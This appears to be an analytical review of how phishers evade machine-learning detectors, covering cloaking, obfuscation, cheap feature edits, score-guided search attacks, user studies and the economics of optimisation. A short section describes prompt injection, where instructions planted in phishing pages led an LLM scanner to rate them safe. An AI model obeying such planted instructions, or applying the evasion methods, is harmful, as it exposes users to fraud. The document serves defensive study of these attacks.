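Researchers have also tried to identify an attack from the altered input. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained a neural network to recognise which attack program had altered a photograph and how large a change the program had allowed. They used five attacks at various strengths, which gave 17 possible answers. One of the five, Square, doesn't need access to the model's gradient, so the test included a distinction between attacks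 that use the gradient and attacks that don't, similar to the one that matters for phishing.

The network was right 99.4 per cent of the time when it received the exact perturbation (the difference between the original and altered images). When it received only the altered image, its accuracy fell to about 55 per cent and varied widely between training runs. Random guessing would have been right about 6 per cent of the time.

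An investigator rarely has the original image, so the researchers also tried to estimate the perturbation. They compressed the altered image with JPEG, which tends to remove faint noise, and subtracted the compressed version from the altered one to approximate the perturbation. The network identified the attack from this approximation 85 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 72 per cent when the researchers added four weaker settings of one attack.

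These results show that different programs leave different traces, at least when nobody tries to hide them. Every image in the test came from a successful attack by one of the five programs, and the network had no output for images that were changed by hand or unaltered. The researchers did not test unknown attacks or attackers who tried to disguise their method.

*Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021) did include unaltered images. In one of its tests, the network recognised several versions of projected gradient descent more than 95 per cent of the time, but it correctly identified only 86.4 per cent of the unaltered images and classified the rest as attacks. If it made errors at the same rate on the 4,600 screenshots from 2022, it would wrongly flag more than 600 of them. Ten real cases would be hard to find among those false positives,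 even if the network flagged all ten.

Other detectors try only to establish whether an input has been altered. *Extending XReason* (2025) tested one with a model that classifies network traffic records as attacks or normal activity. Of 2,821 altered records that fooled the model, the detector identified 1,731, or 61 per cent. It missed the rest even though they were designed to fool only the model.

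A forensic tool that works on published attacks may fail against a criminal who has studied the tool. Nicholson and Emanuele cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The tool would still be useful against careless criminals, and finding even one who used gradients would disprove the claim that no real attacker uses them.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that what investigators can conclude depends mainly on their access to the AI system. Investigators who see only inputs and outputs can report only low-confidence findings, while access to the full model lets them do much more. But a company that runs its own phishing detector already has full access to the model and lacks access only to the phisher's computer.

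Tools seized from a phisher would be the most direct evidence. Code that computes gradients would show that he had the means, but not that he used the code on a particular page. If investigators also recovered his surrogate model and the original logo, they could rerun the code and compare the result with the logo on the phishing page. A close match across thousands of pixels would be very hard to explain by chance.

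## How have phishers evaded detectors since 2022, and do the pages fool people?

Studies of phishing since July 2022 mostly support what analysts found in the commercial detector's uncertain queue, that phishers get past detectors by simple means. The newer studies also describe tactics that a collection of screenshots could hardly show, such as sending scanners a harmless page or attacking without a web page. A phishing page that evades the detector must still fool a person. Volunteers who were shown some of the evasive pages from 2022 recognised them as phishing more often than they recognised ordinary phishing pages.

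### Keeping the page from the scanner

Some phishing sites use cloaking, which means showing different content to different visitors. Someone who follows a link in a phishing email gets a fake login page, while a security company's scanner gets a harmless page. The detector can classify only the page it receives, and it may classify the harmless page correctly, so that page is not an adversarial example even in the broad sense.

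*PhishParrot* (2025), which describes a crawler designed to get past cloaking, cites two earlier counts. In one, 2,831 of 2,933 phishing kits (ready-made packages of files for setting up a phishing site) contained cloaking code. The other covered 112,005 phishing sites over 14 months in 2018 and 2019. The share that used cloaking rose from 23 to 34 per cent in that time, so cloaking was common well before July 2022. These percentages are much lower than the first count partly because the second study looked only for cloaking that runs in the visitor's browser.

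There are fewer figures for later years. Dalton, Gowda and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, collected about 119,000 phishing pages between July 2024 and March 2025 from addresses that people and companies had reported to three services. They write that phishing sites increasingly keep scanners out by putting a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, in front of the page. They don't give a figure, which would be hard to obtain because a crawler that fails the puzzle can't reach the page behind it.

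Every collection of phishing pages can miss sites that hide from scanners. Between July 2021 and July 2023, Ji and colleagues tried to crawl 15.7 million reported phishing addresses and reached only 6.1 million. They attribute the failures to network errors and servers that had shut down, but a site that blocks scanners can look much like one that is offline. The 2022 queue had the same weakness, since the commercial detector would probably have allowed a cloaked site's harmless page without review.

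Phishers can also do without a web page. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. The emails came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition whose members report and check such emails. The language model GPT-5.1 classified what each email asked the reader to do, and on a sample of 1,000 emails its answers agreed almost perfectly with those of two researchers.

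Of the emails, 73 per cent asked the reader to visit a web address. Another 18 per cent, about 527,000 emails, asked only for something else, such as a phone call, a reply or a cryptocurrency payment, which left a detector that inspects web pages with nothing to inspect. About 4 per cent combined several requests, most often a link and a phone number, so the reader could still call the number if the link were blocked.

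Phone numbers have become much more common in fake invoices. In an older collection of phishing emails, Park and colleagues found that 7 per cent of the invoices from 2015 asked for a phone call or similar contact, compared with 47 per cent of those from 2025. Fraudsters may have switched because detectors got better at catching links, or because victims are easier to persuade by phone. We can't tell from the emails which reason mattered more.

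QR codes hide a link from filters that read only text, because the address is in an image. Park and colleagues cite an FBI alert about a North Korean group that used malicious QR codes against American organisations. In their data, only 1,288 of 272,124 images, or about one in 200, were labelled as QR codes. This is an undercount, because each image received a single label and a scanned letter containing a code would count as a document. The count also leaves out codes inside PDF files. Even so, QR codes seem to be far less common in these emails than requests to phone someone.

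### Changing what the detector reads

Other phishers let the scanner read the message but make it harder to interpret. One email reproduced by Park and colleagues has a button that says "Download SSA Document", a reference to the US Social Security Administration. The button's code has the number 33191 between the visible letters, which breaks up the words for a program that reads the code but not for a person who reads the email. If this leads a machine-learning filter to misclassify the email, the email is an adversarial example in the broad sense.

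There is no sign that the phisher optimised the inserted number. It would break up words for any program that reads the raw code, so the phisher did not need a model to choose it. Park and colleagues say that phishing emails routinely contain invisible text. They removed it before their analysis to study what victims see, and they give no count.

Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, did count such techniques, though in only 386 verified phishing emails. They compared ten ways of obscuring an email's body with the scores a spam filter gave. Two were associated with evading the filter. These were putting text inside an image, which spammers were already doing before 2011, and using Base64, a standard encoding that turns content into letters, digits and a few symbols. Faulty web code was associated with higher spam scores, so clumsy attempts at disguise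 may backfire.

The statistical model explained about half of the variation in the scores. Emails with text in images may differ from the rest in other ways, so the association doesn't prove that the images caused the evasion. Another filter might also respond differently.

The best evidence on altered logos in web pages comes from Ji and colleagues, who tested research detectors on up to 451,514 real phishing pages. For each of six detectors, they then examined 1,000 missed pages by hand. The table gives some of their categories for PhishIntention and Phishpedia, the two logo-matching detectors described earlier.

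| What the reviewers saw | Pages PhishIntention missed | Pages Phishpedia missed |
|---|---|---|
| Logo similar to the genuine one | 445 | 264 |
| Outdated logo | 154 | 194 |
| Different background behind the logo | 26 | 157 |
| No logo | 44 | 88 |
| Changed colours | 52 | 58 |
| Pop-up window or blurring | 63 | 36 |
| Logo in a different place | 43 | 36 |
| Capitals changed to lower case, or the reverse | 9 | 32 |
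| Changed size | 8 | 0 |

Many of these alterations also appear among the eleven strategies from 2022, although the proportions differ. The counts describe pages that a particular research model missed, which doesn't mean phishers were trying to beat that model. Few had any reason to, since these models are academic systems.

Outdated logos are the largest visible category for both detectors, and they may reflect neglect more than deliberate evasion, since old phishing kits come with old logos. Ji and colleagues also retrained the detectors after adding about 100 newer logo images to a reference list of roughly 3,000. Phishpedia's detection rate on 312,355 pages imitating brands it knew rose from 74 to 88 per cent, a gain of about 42,000 pages. This supports the conclusion from the 2022 queue that ordinary changes in company branding cause many failures.

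In the same study, Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers might be adjusting logos so that they still look right to people but get a similarity score just below Phishpedia's detection threshold of 0.83. Among the pages Phishpedia missed, 206 had a logo that looked much like the genuine one and that the detector had located correctly. Of these, 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the threshold.

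A simpler explanation is that the researchers looked only at missed pages, so the scores had to be below 0.83, and logos that look genuine to a person tend to score fairly high. Together, these would put most of the scores in that range even if nobody had manipulated anything. A cluster of scores just under 0.83 with a gap just above it would be better evidence of manipulation, because ordinary variation would produce scores on both sides of the threshold.

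Phishers can also vary what a detector reads by having a language model write a new version of a message for each recipient, which does not involve computing a gradient of the detector. Park and colleagues' study can't show how common this is, because the researchers classified what the emails said, not how the phishers wrote them. Some of the variation in those emails was cruder than a language model would produce. For example, many extortion emails had subject lines that differed only in punctuation.

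### Instructions addressed to AI scanners

Some newer detectors use a language model to read the page, so phishers can write instructions to the model. In laboratory tests described in *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), instructions planted in phishing pages caused GPT-5 to classify some of the pages as safe. People used the same technique, prompt injection, on the remoteli.io Twitter bot. A confirmed criminal case would show a phisher deliberately attacking the model itself, in plain language and without gradients.

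The largest recent collection of phishing emails can't show whether phishers write commands to manipulate AI classifiers. Park and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to ignore any commands in the emails it was classifying, but they don't report how many emails contained them. They had also already deleted the invisible text, where a phisher would be most likely to put such commands.

MITRE grades hidden instructions as shown in tests but not in a recorded crime. That grade covers all language models, including those used as scanners. But a successful attack on a scanner could go unrecorded, because the scanner would report the page as safe and nobody would have a reason to look at it.

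Once someone looks, though, this kind of attack is far easier to prove than a gradient-based one, because a sentence telling an AI scanner to approve the page leaves little doubt about its purpose. Companies that store the emails and pages they scan could search them for such sentences, including in hidden text, and publish the results. Even a count of zero would be more informative than a count of zero gradient-based pages, because reviewers could recognise the attack.

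### How Chrome's detector fails

The studies so far describe what phishers do, but few show how a detector in everyday use responds. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It followed the phishing protection in Google Chrome, whose code is largely public, from 2019 to 2023.

Chrome downloads its classifiers to the user's computer. When someone opens a page, one classifier examines its address, code and text, and a newer one compares its appearance with known targets. If either score is above its threshold, Chrome warns the user and reports the page to Google. Google's servers then evaluate the page separately and may add its address to a blocklist that also protects users of Firefox and Safari.

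In April 2023, the researchers put harmless copies of phishing pages online and visited them in Chrome without reporting them to anyone. They waited seven days to see which addresses Google would block.

| Type of test page | Pages | Blocked within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Login form, no cloaking | 105 | 57 |
| Login form, with cloaking | 70 | 4 |
| No login form at first | 70 | 0 |

Pages of the last type required visitors to scan a QR code or take some other step before logging in. None of the 70 was blocked, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the true blocking rate at about 4 per cent. Google was also slow to block the pages it did catch, blocking none in the first half hour and only about 10 per cent of the uncloaked login pages in the first hour.

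Real phishers use pages without login forms. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022), 4,459 addresses, about 14 per cent of the total, had no fields for passwords or similar details. Some of these pages had a button leading to a phishing page elsewhere, and others displayed one inside a frame. Ji and colleagues examined 4,190 phishing pages, one from each group of similar pages, and found that 2,155 did not ask for credentials. Phishers may have several reasons for designing pages this way, but a detector that depends on finding a login form will miss them.

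Pourmohamad and colleagues also tested Chrome's classifier on real phishing pages from PhishTank, a public list. They report a detection rate of 14 per cent, but the paper is inconsistent about when it was measured. One passage links the figure to a test of 300 pages in May 2020, and another says that the rate rose to 14 per cent only with the latest model. The figure suggests that the classifier missed most phishing pages at some point in the study.

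About a third of the 300 pages never reached the classifier. Chrome stops if extracting a page's features takes more than half a second, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker could exploit this limit. They also say that real attackers have done so, citing the pages that escaped classification, but their logs are poor evidence for that. The most common cause of these failures, at 37 per cent, was that the model did not load. Problems with extracting features accounted for only 11 per cent, or about 11 pages, and even those pages may have been slow without any intent to evade detection.

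Newer research suggests that browsers can detect more phishing pages. In *PhishLang*, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) trained a small language model to read the parts of a page's code that matter most for phishing, such as forms, links and scripts. They used it to find 25,796 phishing addresses on a live feed between September 2023 and January 2024. They also built it into a browser extension, which detected 91 per cent of new phishing pages in their test, more than twice as many as the next best tool. The 14 per cent they quote for Google's detector is from Pourmohamad and colleagues, not a second measurement.

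False alarms complicate the comparison with Chrome. In an offline test, the PhishLang model found 96 per cent of the phishing pages, and 95 per cent of the pages it flagged were phishing. Nearly half of the pages in that dataset were phishing, which implies that the model flagged about 4 per cent of the harmless ones. Dalton and colleagues consider phishing rates between 0.05 and 5 per cent more realistic. At 0.05 per cent, a million pages would include 500 phishing pages. The model would catch about 480 of them and also flag some 40,000 harmless pages.

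A product could reduce false alarms by skipping well-known sites, as Chrome does. But Google still has good reason to set a strict threshold for a browser with about three billion users, even if it misses more phishing as a result. Pourmohamad and colleagues did not measure Chrome's false alarms, so their results can't show whether Google struck a reasonable balance.

### Two experiments with volunteers

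A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to deceive someone. Two experiments tested whether such pages do, using pages from the commercial detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied.

In *Do Users Fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people 18 web pages that had evaded one component of the detector. They did not tell participants that the study was about phishing, because people who expect phishing are more suspicious. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including people who worked in IT, but most participants easily recognised other pages as phishing.

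Yuan and colleagues criticise this design because participants who don't know the task may give unreliable answers. They also point out that it included no ordinary phishing pages for comparison. The experiment could therefore show that evasive pages deceive people, but not whether the alterations make a page more or less convincing.

They designed their own study, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), to make that comparison. In July and August 2023 they recruited 470 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and told them the task was to spot phishing. Each person rated 15 screenshots, each for a different well-known brand, on a six-point scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". The screenshots did not include the web address.

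Every participant saw seven genuine pages and eight phishing pages. Half of the participants saw only ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four of the evasive pages from July 2022 and four that the researchers had altered themselves, each in a different way. All four altered pages had evaded a detector the researchers had trained, which caught 98 per cent of unaltered phishing pages.

| Type of page | Participants who judged it correctly |
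|---|---|
| Genuine pages | 86% in one group, 88% in the other |
| Ordinary phishing pages | 51% |
| Evasive pages from July 2022 | 63% |
| Altered by the researchers: spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Altered by the researchers: extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |

Spelling mistakes made phishing pages much easier to recognise. The other three alterations had no statistically significant effect, even though replacing the whole background changes far more of the picture than swapping a few letters. Only three of the 89 explanations analysed for pages with a new background mentioned it. These results suggest that a phisher can make a large change without making the page easier to recognise, as long as people don't associate the change with fraud.

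People who often visited a brand's website were slightly worse at judging whether a page really belonged to it. Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence is the reason. One participant who had just checked a real Wells Fargo account was certain that a fake Wells Fargo page was genuine.

The difference between 63 and 51 per cent is statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that the evasive alterations made people suspicious. The ordinary phishing pages came from a dataset published in 2018 and covered all 15 brands, while the evasive ones came from 2022 and covered only eight. Participants who saw the evasive pages also saw a page full of spelling mistakes, which may have made them more alert. Of the explanations they gave for their ratings of the evasive pages, 22 per cent mentioned the text and only 9 per cent mentioned the logo. So careless writing may have given away many of these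 pages, and the altered logos that confused the detector may have raised little suspicion.

### When an evasive alteration is worth making

The number of people a page deceives depends on both the detector and the reader. If $n$ people would visit the page, $q$ is the chance that it gets past the detector and $f$ is the share of visitors it deceives, the expected number of victims is

$$V = n \times q \times f$$

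An alteration helps the phisher only if it raises $q$, the page's chance of getting past the detector, by a larger factor than it lowers $f$, the page's chance of deceiving a person who sees it. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, ordinary phishing pages deceived 49 per cent of participants and pages with spelling mistakes deceived 15 per cent. Spelling mistakes must therefore more than triple $q$ to help the phisher.

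Suppose that the detector misses 10 per cent of ordinary phishing pages, and that either spelling mistakes or a new background would raise this to 50 per cent. With 1,000 potential visitors, the ordinary page would deceive 49 people on average, the misspelt page 75 and the page with the new background about 250. Spelling mistakes would help the phisher, but a new background would help much more, because it evades the detector just as often and fools far more of the people who see the page.

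Spelling mistakes don't help a phisher against a weak detector. If more than about 31 per cent of unaltered phishing pages already get through, misspelt pages deceive fewer people even if every one of them evades the detector. The evasive pages from 2022 deceived 37 per cent of participants. If their alterations caused that lower rate, the corresponding limit for them is about 76 per cent. Chrome's detector reportedly catches only 14 per cent of phishing pages and lets 86 per cent through, so a phisher facing only that detector would deceive more people with unaltered pages.

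These limits are rough, because the participants were expecting phishing and could not check the address. The calculation also leaves out what happens after someone becomes suspicious. When Pourmohamad and colleagues tested uncloaked pages in May 2020, desktop Chrome eventually blocked 137 of the 140 they had reported to Google and none of the 105 they had not. One visitor who reports a suspicious page can therefore deprive the phisher of all later visitors.

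## Why would an attacker choose a cheaper method than computing gradients?

Altering pages to get more of them past a detector is worthwhile only if it earns the attacker more than it costs. Computing a gradient is easy once an attacker has a suitable model and a way to turn the result into a working page, but both are hard to get, and simple tricks require neither. In contests and laboratory tests, people have beaten phishing and malware detectors without gradients. But some of the same results suggest that automated optimisation can be worth the effort for an attacker who sees the detector's scores or has many pages to use it on.

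### Facebook's four layers

Spammers constantly attack Facebook. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, describes four layers of defence that a spammer must get through to post, say, a pornographic image with a link. One of the paper's authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

The automation layer checks whether a script or bot is behind an action, including reading as well as posting, and covers visitors who have not logged in. The access layer checks whether the account legitimately obtained its permission to post, because most malicious activity comes from fake or stolen accounts. The activity layer checks behaviour, such as how fast the account acts and how it interacts with other users. The application layer examines the content, and the deep learning models that researchers usually attack are most useful in this layer.

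Computing noise from the image classifier's gradient does nothing to get a spammer past the first three layers. If Facebook blocks him, he usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The layers also influence each other. If an account looks suspicious at the access layer, but not suspicious enough to block, the activity layer may allow it fewer actions. A further step chooses whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait, and the spammer can get different responses to the same image.

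Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first three layers stops half of the posts that reach it, and that the image classifier stops 90 per cent of the rest. Of 1,000 posts, 125 reach the classifier and about 12 get through. With a perfect adversarial example, the spammer would get all 125 through, which is ten times as many but only about 112 more posts. If the classifier were the site's only defence, the gain would be 900 posts.

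Estimating a gradient from queries would be harder still. On these figures, Facebook blocks seven posts in eight for reasons unrelated to the image, and the spammer doesn't know which ones. The attack on Google Cloud Vision took about 20,000 queries per image. To get that many answers from Facebook's classifier, the spammer would need at least 160,000 posts, and the automation layer is there to stop such traffic.

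Spammers also can't easily avoid attention by posting less. Few people buy counterfeit sunglasses, so each spam post earns very little and a spammer must post a great deal to make money. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a patient spammer who imitates ordinary users is harder to catch, but they expect this to be rare because it takes a lot of effort for a small return. They give no figures for how much each layer stops, so outsiders can't check how well the layered defense works.

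### Invisible systems, and one that isn't

Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish invisible systems from closed ones. Google Translate is closed because users can't inspect its code, but anyone can type in a sentence and read the result. Facebook's spam defences and the commercial phishing detector from 2022 are invisible because outsiders can't see their output directly.

This hampers query-based attackers much more than attackers with a surrogate model, who need the real system only for the final attempt. Researchers have also designed attacks for such conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others on an attacker who alters live network traffic without knowing which packets will follow.

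Detectors that run on the user's computer, as Chrome's does, are far more exposed. *SpacePhish* cites a study in which Liang and others cracked and evaded a phishing detector of this kind after more than 24 hours of constant queries. *SpacePhish* describes reverse engineering as a huge investment for a phisher, since the detector's owner can undo the work by retraining the model. But a day of computer time is a small obstacle for a criminal with the necessary skills, so lack of access can't explain why phishers would not optimise their pages against Chrome. Phishers may have no need to, if Chrome's classifier misses most phishing pages anyway.

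### What contestants did with free queries

Contests remove most of the access problem. In the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), where entrants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors, every detector returned its exact score. Entrants could send unlimited queries during the 42 days, but if teams tied on evasions, the organisers ranked the one with fewer queries higher. Four teams achieved a perfect result.

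| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (two scientists from Kaspersky) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third (one person) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Seven detectors scored each page, so submitting all ten pages once used 70 queries. The winners used the equivalent of fewer than five full submissions, and the fourth team used the equivalent of about 143. The winners relied on detailed knowledge of web code, while the fourth team probably automated most of its work.

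Researchers often judge an attack by how many queries it uses, and the winners used the fewest. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading because it leaves out people's time. They say the winning pair took eight times as long as the person in third place, but two people working for 42 days is 84 person-days, which is seven times the other person's 12.

Even the ratio of seven is unreliable, because it counts every day since the start of the contest as a day of work, and the winners said they had waited to see how others did. Counting only the days between each team's first and last submissions gives 22 person-days against 7, a ratio of about three. The true ratio is unknown because the organisers logged submissions but not hours worked.

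The winners also said that they had considered "a classic model replication attack", which means training a surrogate model, but gave up the idea when they saw that the leader had a perfect score with only 343 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the second team reached that score on day 41, ten days after the winners' first submission. They suggest that the winners might have built the surrogate if there had been no public leaderboard, since that approach takes more queries but possibly less human effort.

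When queries are free and the detector returns exact scores, running automated optimisation overnight may cost less than the time of someone who knows web code well. Outside contests, attackers usually get little feedback, which makes expertise and guessing more attractive.

The 2020 malware contest tested simple methods against detectors whose makers expected attacks. In the first phase, entrants submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90 per cent of malware, flag at most 1 per cent of harmless files and respond within five seconds. In the second phase, attackers received 50 malicious Windows programs to disguise and could see the detectors' scores.

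The winning detector, by Quiring and others, combined signatures of known malware with machine learning and a layer designed to anticipate attackers who query repeatedly. It stopped 77 per cent of the altered malware submitted in the second phase. Ceschin and others won that phase by hiding each of 50 malicious programs inside another program, and all 50 evaded every detector, including Quiring's. Ceschin's team knew of the complex methods in research papers but wrote that simple, known techniques were enough. However, Quiring's machine-learning component examined files without running them, so a product that also monitors running programs might have caught the hidden malware.

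### Cheap edits against phishing detectors

In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese and colleagues measured how much a phisher can achieve with almost no effort. They built 18 detectors from three algorithms, three feature sets and two collections of web pages, and tested each against 12 attacks. The attacks that took the least effort replaced the page's address with a shortened link, changed the ratio of internal to external links, or did both. The researchers changed the ratio by adding 50 invisible internal links or by wrapping existing links in code that kept the detector from counting them.

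Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti extended the study in *Multi-SpacePhish* (2024). They say the low-effort attacks need about a dozen lines of code and a very rough understanding of detectors, which a phisher could get from research papers. The attacks also need no queries.

Both papers summarise the drop in detection as 3 to 10 per cent, but results for individual detectors vary much more. On one collection, a logistic regression using features of both the address and the code caught 86 per cent of the test pages before the attack and 36 per cent after it. The detection rates of the other two algorithms fell from nearly 95 per cent to about 80. On the other collection, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, showed no statistically significant change. The papers call such detectors "immune", but the *p*-value of 0.22 means only that the difference could easily be due to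 chance.

Guessing can also backfire. A random forest that used only web addresses caught 56 per cent of the unaltered pages and about 84 per cent of those with shortened addresses. A phisher who couldn't see the detector's response would not know that shortening the addresses had made his pages easier to detect.

The more demanding attacks required the phisher to know the detector's exact thresholds or be able to write to its memory. Changing the features just before they reached the model defeated most of the detectors that used both kinds of features, but an attacker would first have to compromise the detector. In the 2024 extension, Yuan and colleagues also changed the page and the features at the same time, which could reduce detection from 95 per cent to zero.

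These experiments support the view that attacks needing fewer resources are usually less effective. They don't show how much gradients would help, because none of the 12 attackers in the original study could see the model or its output, so all had to guess. The researchers ranked the attacks by judging what resources each one requires, without measuring time or money.

### A search program that needs no gradient

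Montaruli and colleagues directly compared a low-effort edit with an optimised attack. They tested six *SpacePhish*-type detectors, each set to flag 1 per cent of harmless pages. The table shows the share of phishing pages the detectors caught when the pages were unaltered, when 50 hidden internal links had been added, and when the researchers' search program had altered them.

| Detector | Unaltered | 50 hidden links | Search program |
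|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, code features | 81% | 33% | 0% |
| Neural network, code and address | 94% | 93% | 0% |
| Random forest, code features | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| Random forest, code and address | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, code features | 72% | 51% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, code and address | 86% | 77% | 0% |

The program first tries 11 one-time edits, such as disguising a hidden form field, and keeps each one that lowers the score. It then adds hidden elements in small batches, trying five kinds each round and keeping the best if it lowers the score. The first 11 queries alone brought detection below 50 per cent for five of the six detectors and to 53 per cent for the other.

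Optimisation made the attack much more effective. Against the strongest detector, adding 50 hidden links reduced detection by one percentage point, while the search program got every page through. The program didn't need gradients, which would have been hard to use because many of the features change in jumps. An attacker who could see the scores would therefore have had little reason to compute them.

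Most phishers can't see such scores. Montaruli and colleagues note that people can query some detectors through VirusTotal, a service that checks submissions with many security products. They also say their method could in principle work with verdicts alone. They tested neither possibility and left commercial detectors to future work.

### The cheapest change that works

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) calculates the least effort needed to get each page past a detector. It uses a standard dataset of 11,055 websites, each with 30 features marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate.

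The researchers scored every change by how long it takes. One unit is work a phisher can finish within a day, and four units is work that takes several weeks. Moving a feature of the page's surface from suspicious to legitimate, for example by installing a free security certificate, takes two units, or one per step. The same improvement in the domain's age or traffic takes eight.

The researchers trained four models, which classified between 93 and 97 per cent of the test sites correctly. For 300 phishing sites that all four models caught, a program searched for the changes that would make each model accept the site with the least effort. The median effort was two units for every model, equivalent to fully changing one surface feature. The three most frequently changed features accounted for between 82 and 96 per cent of all changes, depending on the model.

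Allagan and colleagues also state a general limit. Let $c_{\min}$ be the cost of the cheapest possible change, and let $\alpha$ be the share of detected phishing pages that can evade the model with one such change. Then

$$\Pr(\text{cheapest evasion} \le c_{\min}) \ge \alpha$$

This follows from the definitions, as they acknowledge. They also say that no classifier can do better unless its designers change the features or the costs, but $\alpha$ depends on the classifier too, so a model with a smaller $\alpha$ could. The agreement between four quite different models is better evidence that cheap features are the problem.

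These results mean that a phisher often needs only a small, easy change, if he knows which one to make. The search program could check the model's output after every change, whereas he would have to guess and would usually need more effort. The study also changed numbers in a dataset rather than working web pages, and its units don't convert into money.

Allagan and colleagues cite a study by Oest and others in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours. An attacker whose page will be gone tomorrow has little reason to spend a week perfecting it, though he might still buy or build a tool to reuse on the next page.

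### When an optimiser pays for itself

Suppose, using invented figures, that a simple trick costs $50 to develop and saves 20 per cent of the pages a detector would otherwise block. A program that optimises pages, with or without gradients, costs $5,000 and saves 60 per cent. Each saved page earns the attacker $20, and using either method on another page costs nothing.

For 100 pages, the trick brings in $400 and makes a profit of $350, while the optimiser brings in $1,200 and loses $3,800. The optimiser covers its own cost at 417 pages, but the trick is still more profitable at that point. If $C$ is the cost of a method, $s$ the share of pages it saves and $v$ the earnings per saved page, the two are equally profitable when the number of pages is

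$$n^* = \frac{C_{\text{optimiser}} - C_{\text{trick}}}{v\,(s_{\text{optimiser}} - s_{\text{trick}})} = \frac{5000 - 50}{20 \times (0.6 - 0.2)} \approx 619$$

Above about 619 pages, the optimiser is the better choice. If its cost falls to $500, the break-even point falls to about 56.

The break-even point also depends on how well the trick works. If the trick saves half of the pages instead of a fifth, the attacker needs 2,475 pages before the optimiser becomes the better choice. If the trick works as well as the optimiser, as hiding malware inside another program did in the 2020 contest, the optimiser never becomes the better choice. Other layers of defence also raise the break-even point. If they stop seven pages in eight regardless of what the attacker does to the model, he needs eight times as many pages as in the original case, or 4,950.

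A large operation could reach these numbers. Apruzzese and colleagues note in *SpacePhish* that phishers create thousands of websites every day. A seller of phishing kits with 100 customers, each using 50 pages, would have 5,000 pages to spread the cost across. The optimiser would then make $55,000 and the trick $19,950. So if the biggest phishing operations don't use optimisers, the cost of building one is probably not the only reason. They may also lack feedback from the detectors, or expect security companies to block the optimised pages quickly.

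### The cost of engineering

Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, argued in a July 2022 Twitter discussion (reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues) that computing an adversarial example takes fewer resources than engineering a tool that produces diverse attacks with no obvious feature in common. Without that diversity, a security company can find what the files share and quickly block them all.

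Berlin bet that if someone used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within hours, and that the block would force the attacker to rewrite the tool. In the example above, the attacker would then pay for the optimiser more than once. If the company blocked the optimiser's output after 300 pages and a rewrite cost another $5,000, each version would bring in $3,600, for a loss of $1,400.

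Battista Biggio, who has studied attacks on machine learning for many years, replied that it depends on the attack. Some changes, such as adding sections to a program file, are legitimate, which makes them harder to block by rule. But he agreed that a full commercial antivirus product is harder to bypass than a single model, and said his group had never tried to bypass one.

Apruzzese and colleagues think Berlin had mass attacks in mind, while many research papers imagine an attacker who makes a few subtle ones. An attacker who builds an optimiser for ordinary phishing needs to produce many pages to recover its cost, but the more he produces, the sooner someone notices what they have in common.

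Targeted attacks could avoid this problem because each success may be worth far more. If a saved page earned $2,000 instead of $20, the optimiser would become more profitable than the trick at about six pages. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that targeted attackers would probably design entirely new pages rather than make cheap changes to old ones.

Berlin's prediction was about malware, his company sells protection against malware, and he offered no test of the prediction. His point about engineering is still more convincing than the idea that attackers avoid gradients because of the computation. One gradient takes little computing power, but a working tool needs people to write edits, check that pages still work, and replace edits that companies learn to recognise.

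### Coding agents and open models

Engineering may have become much cheaper since 2022. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs on instruction, can do some of the work that Berlin considered expensive. If they cut the cost of the optimiser from $5,000 to $500, the break-even point would fall from 619 pages to 56, as calculated above. Making the trick ten times cheaper as well would raise it only to about 62. Making the trick work better would matter more. If it saved half of the pages, the break-even point with a $500 optimiser would be 225.

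The tenfold reduction is an assumption, because none of the contests and experiments described here measured an attacker working with a coding agent. Even Allagan and colleagues, in their 2026 study, estimated the cost of changing a website but left out the cost of building the program that finds the changes.

Some of the engineering was publicly available before attackers could ask an agent to do it. Montaruli and colleagues published their source code with their paper in 2023, but the code targets the features of particular research detectors. An agent might help an attacker adapt it to another detector, or write new edits after a company blocked the old ones. The second use would weaken Berlin's argument most, because each rewrite would take less work. But an agent can't supply confidence scores that the detector's owner doesn't reveal, or make a new domain older.

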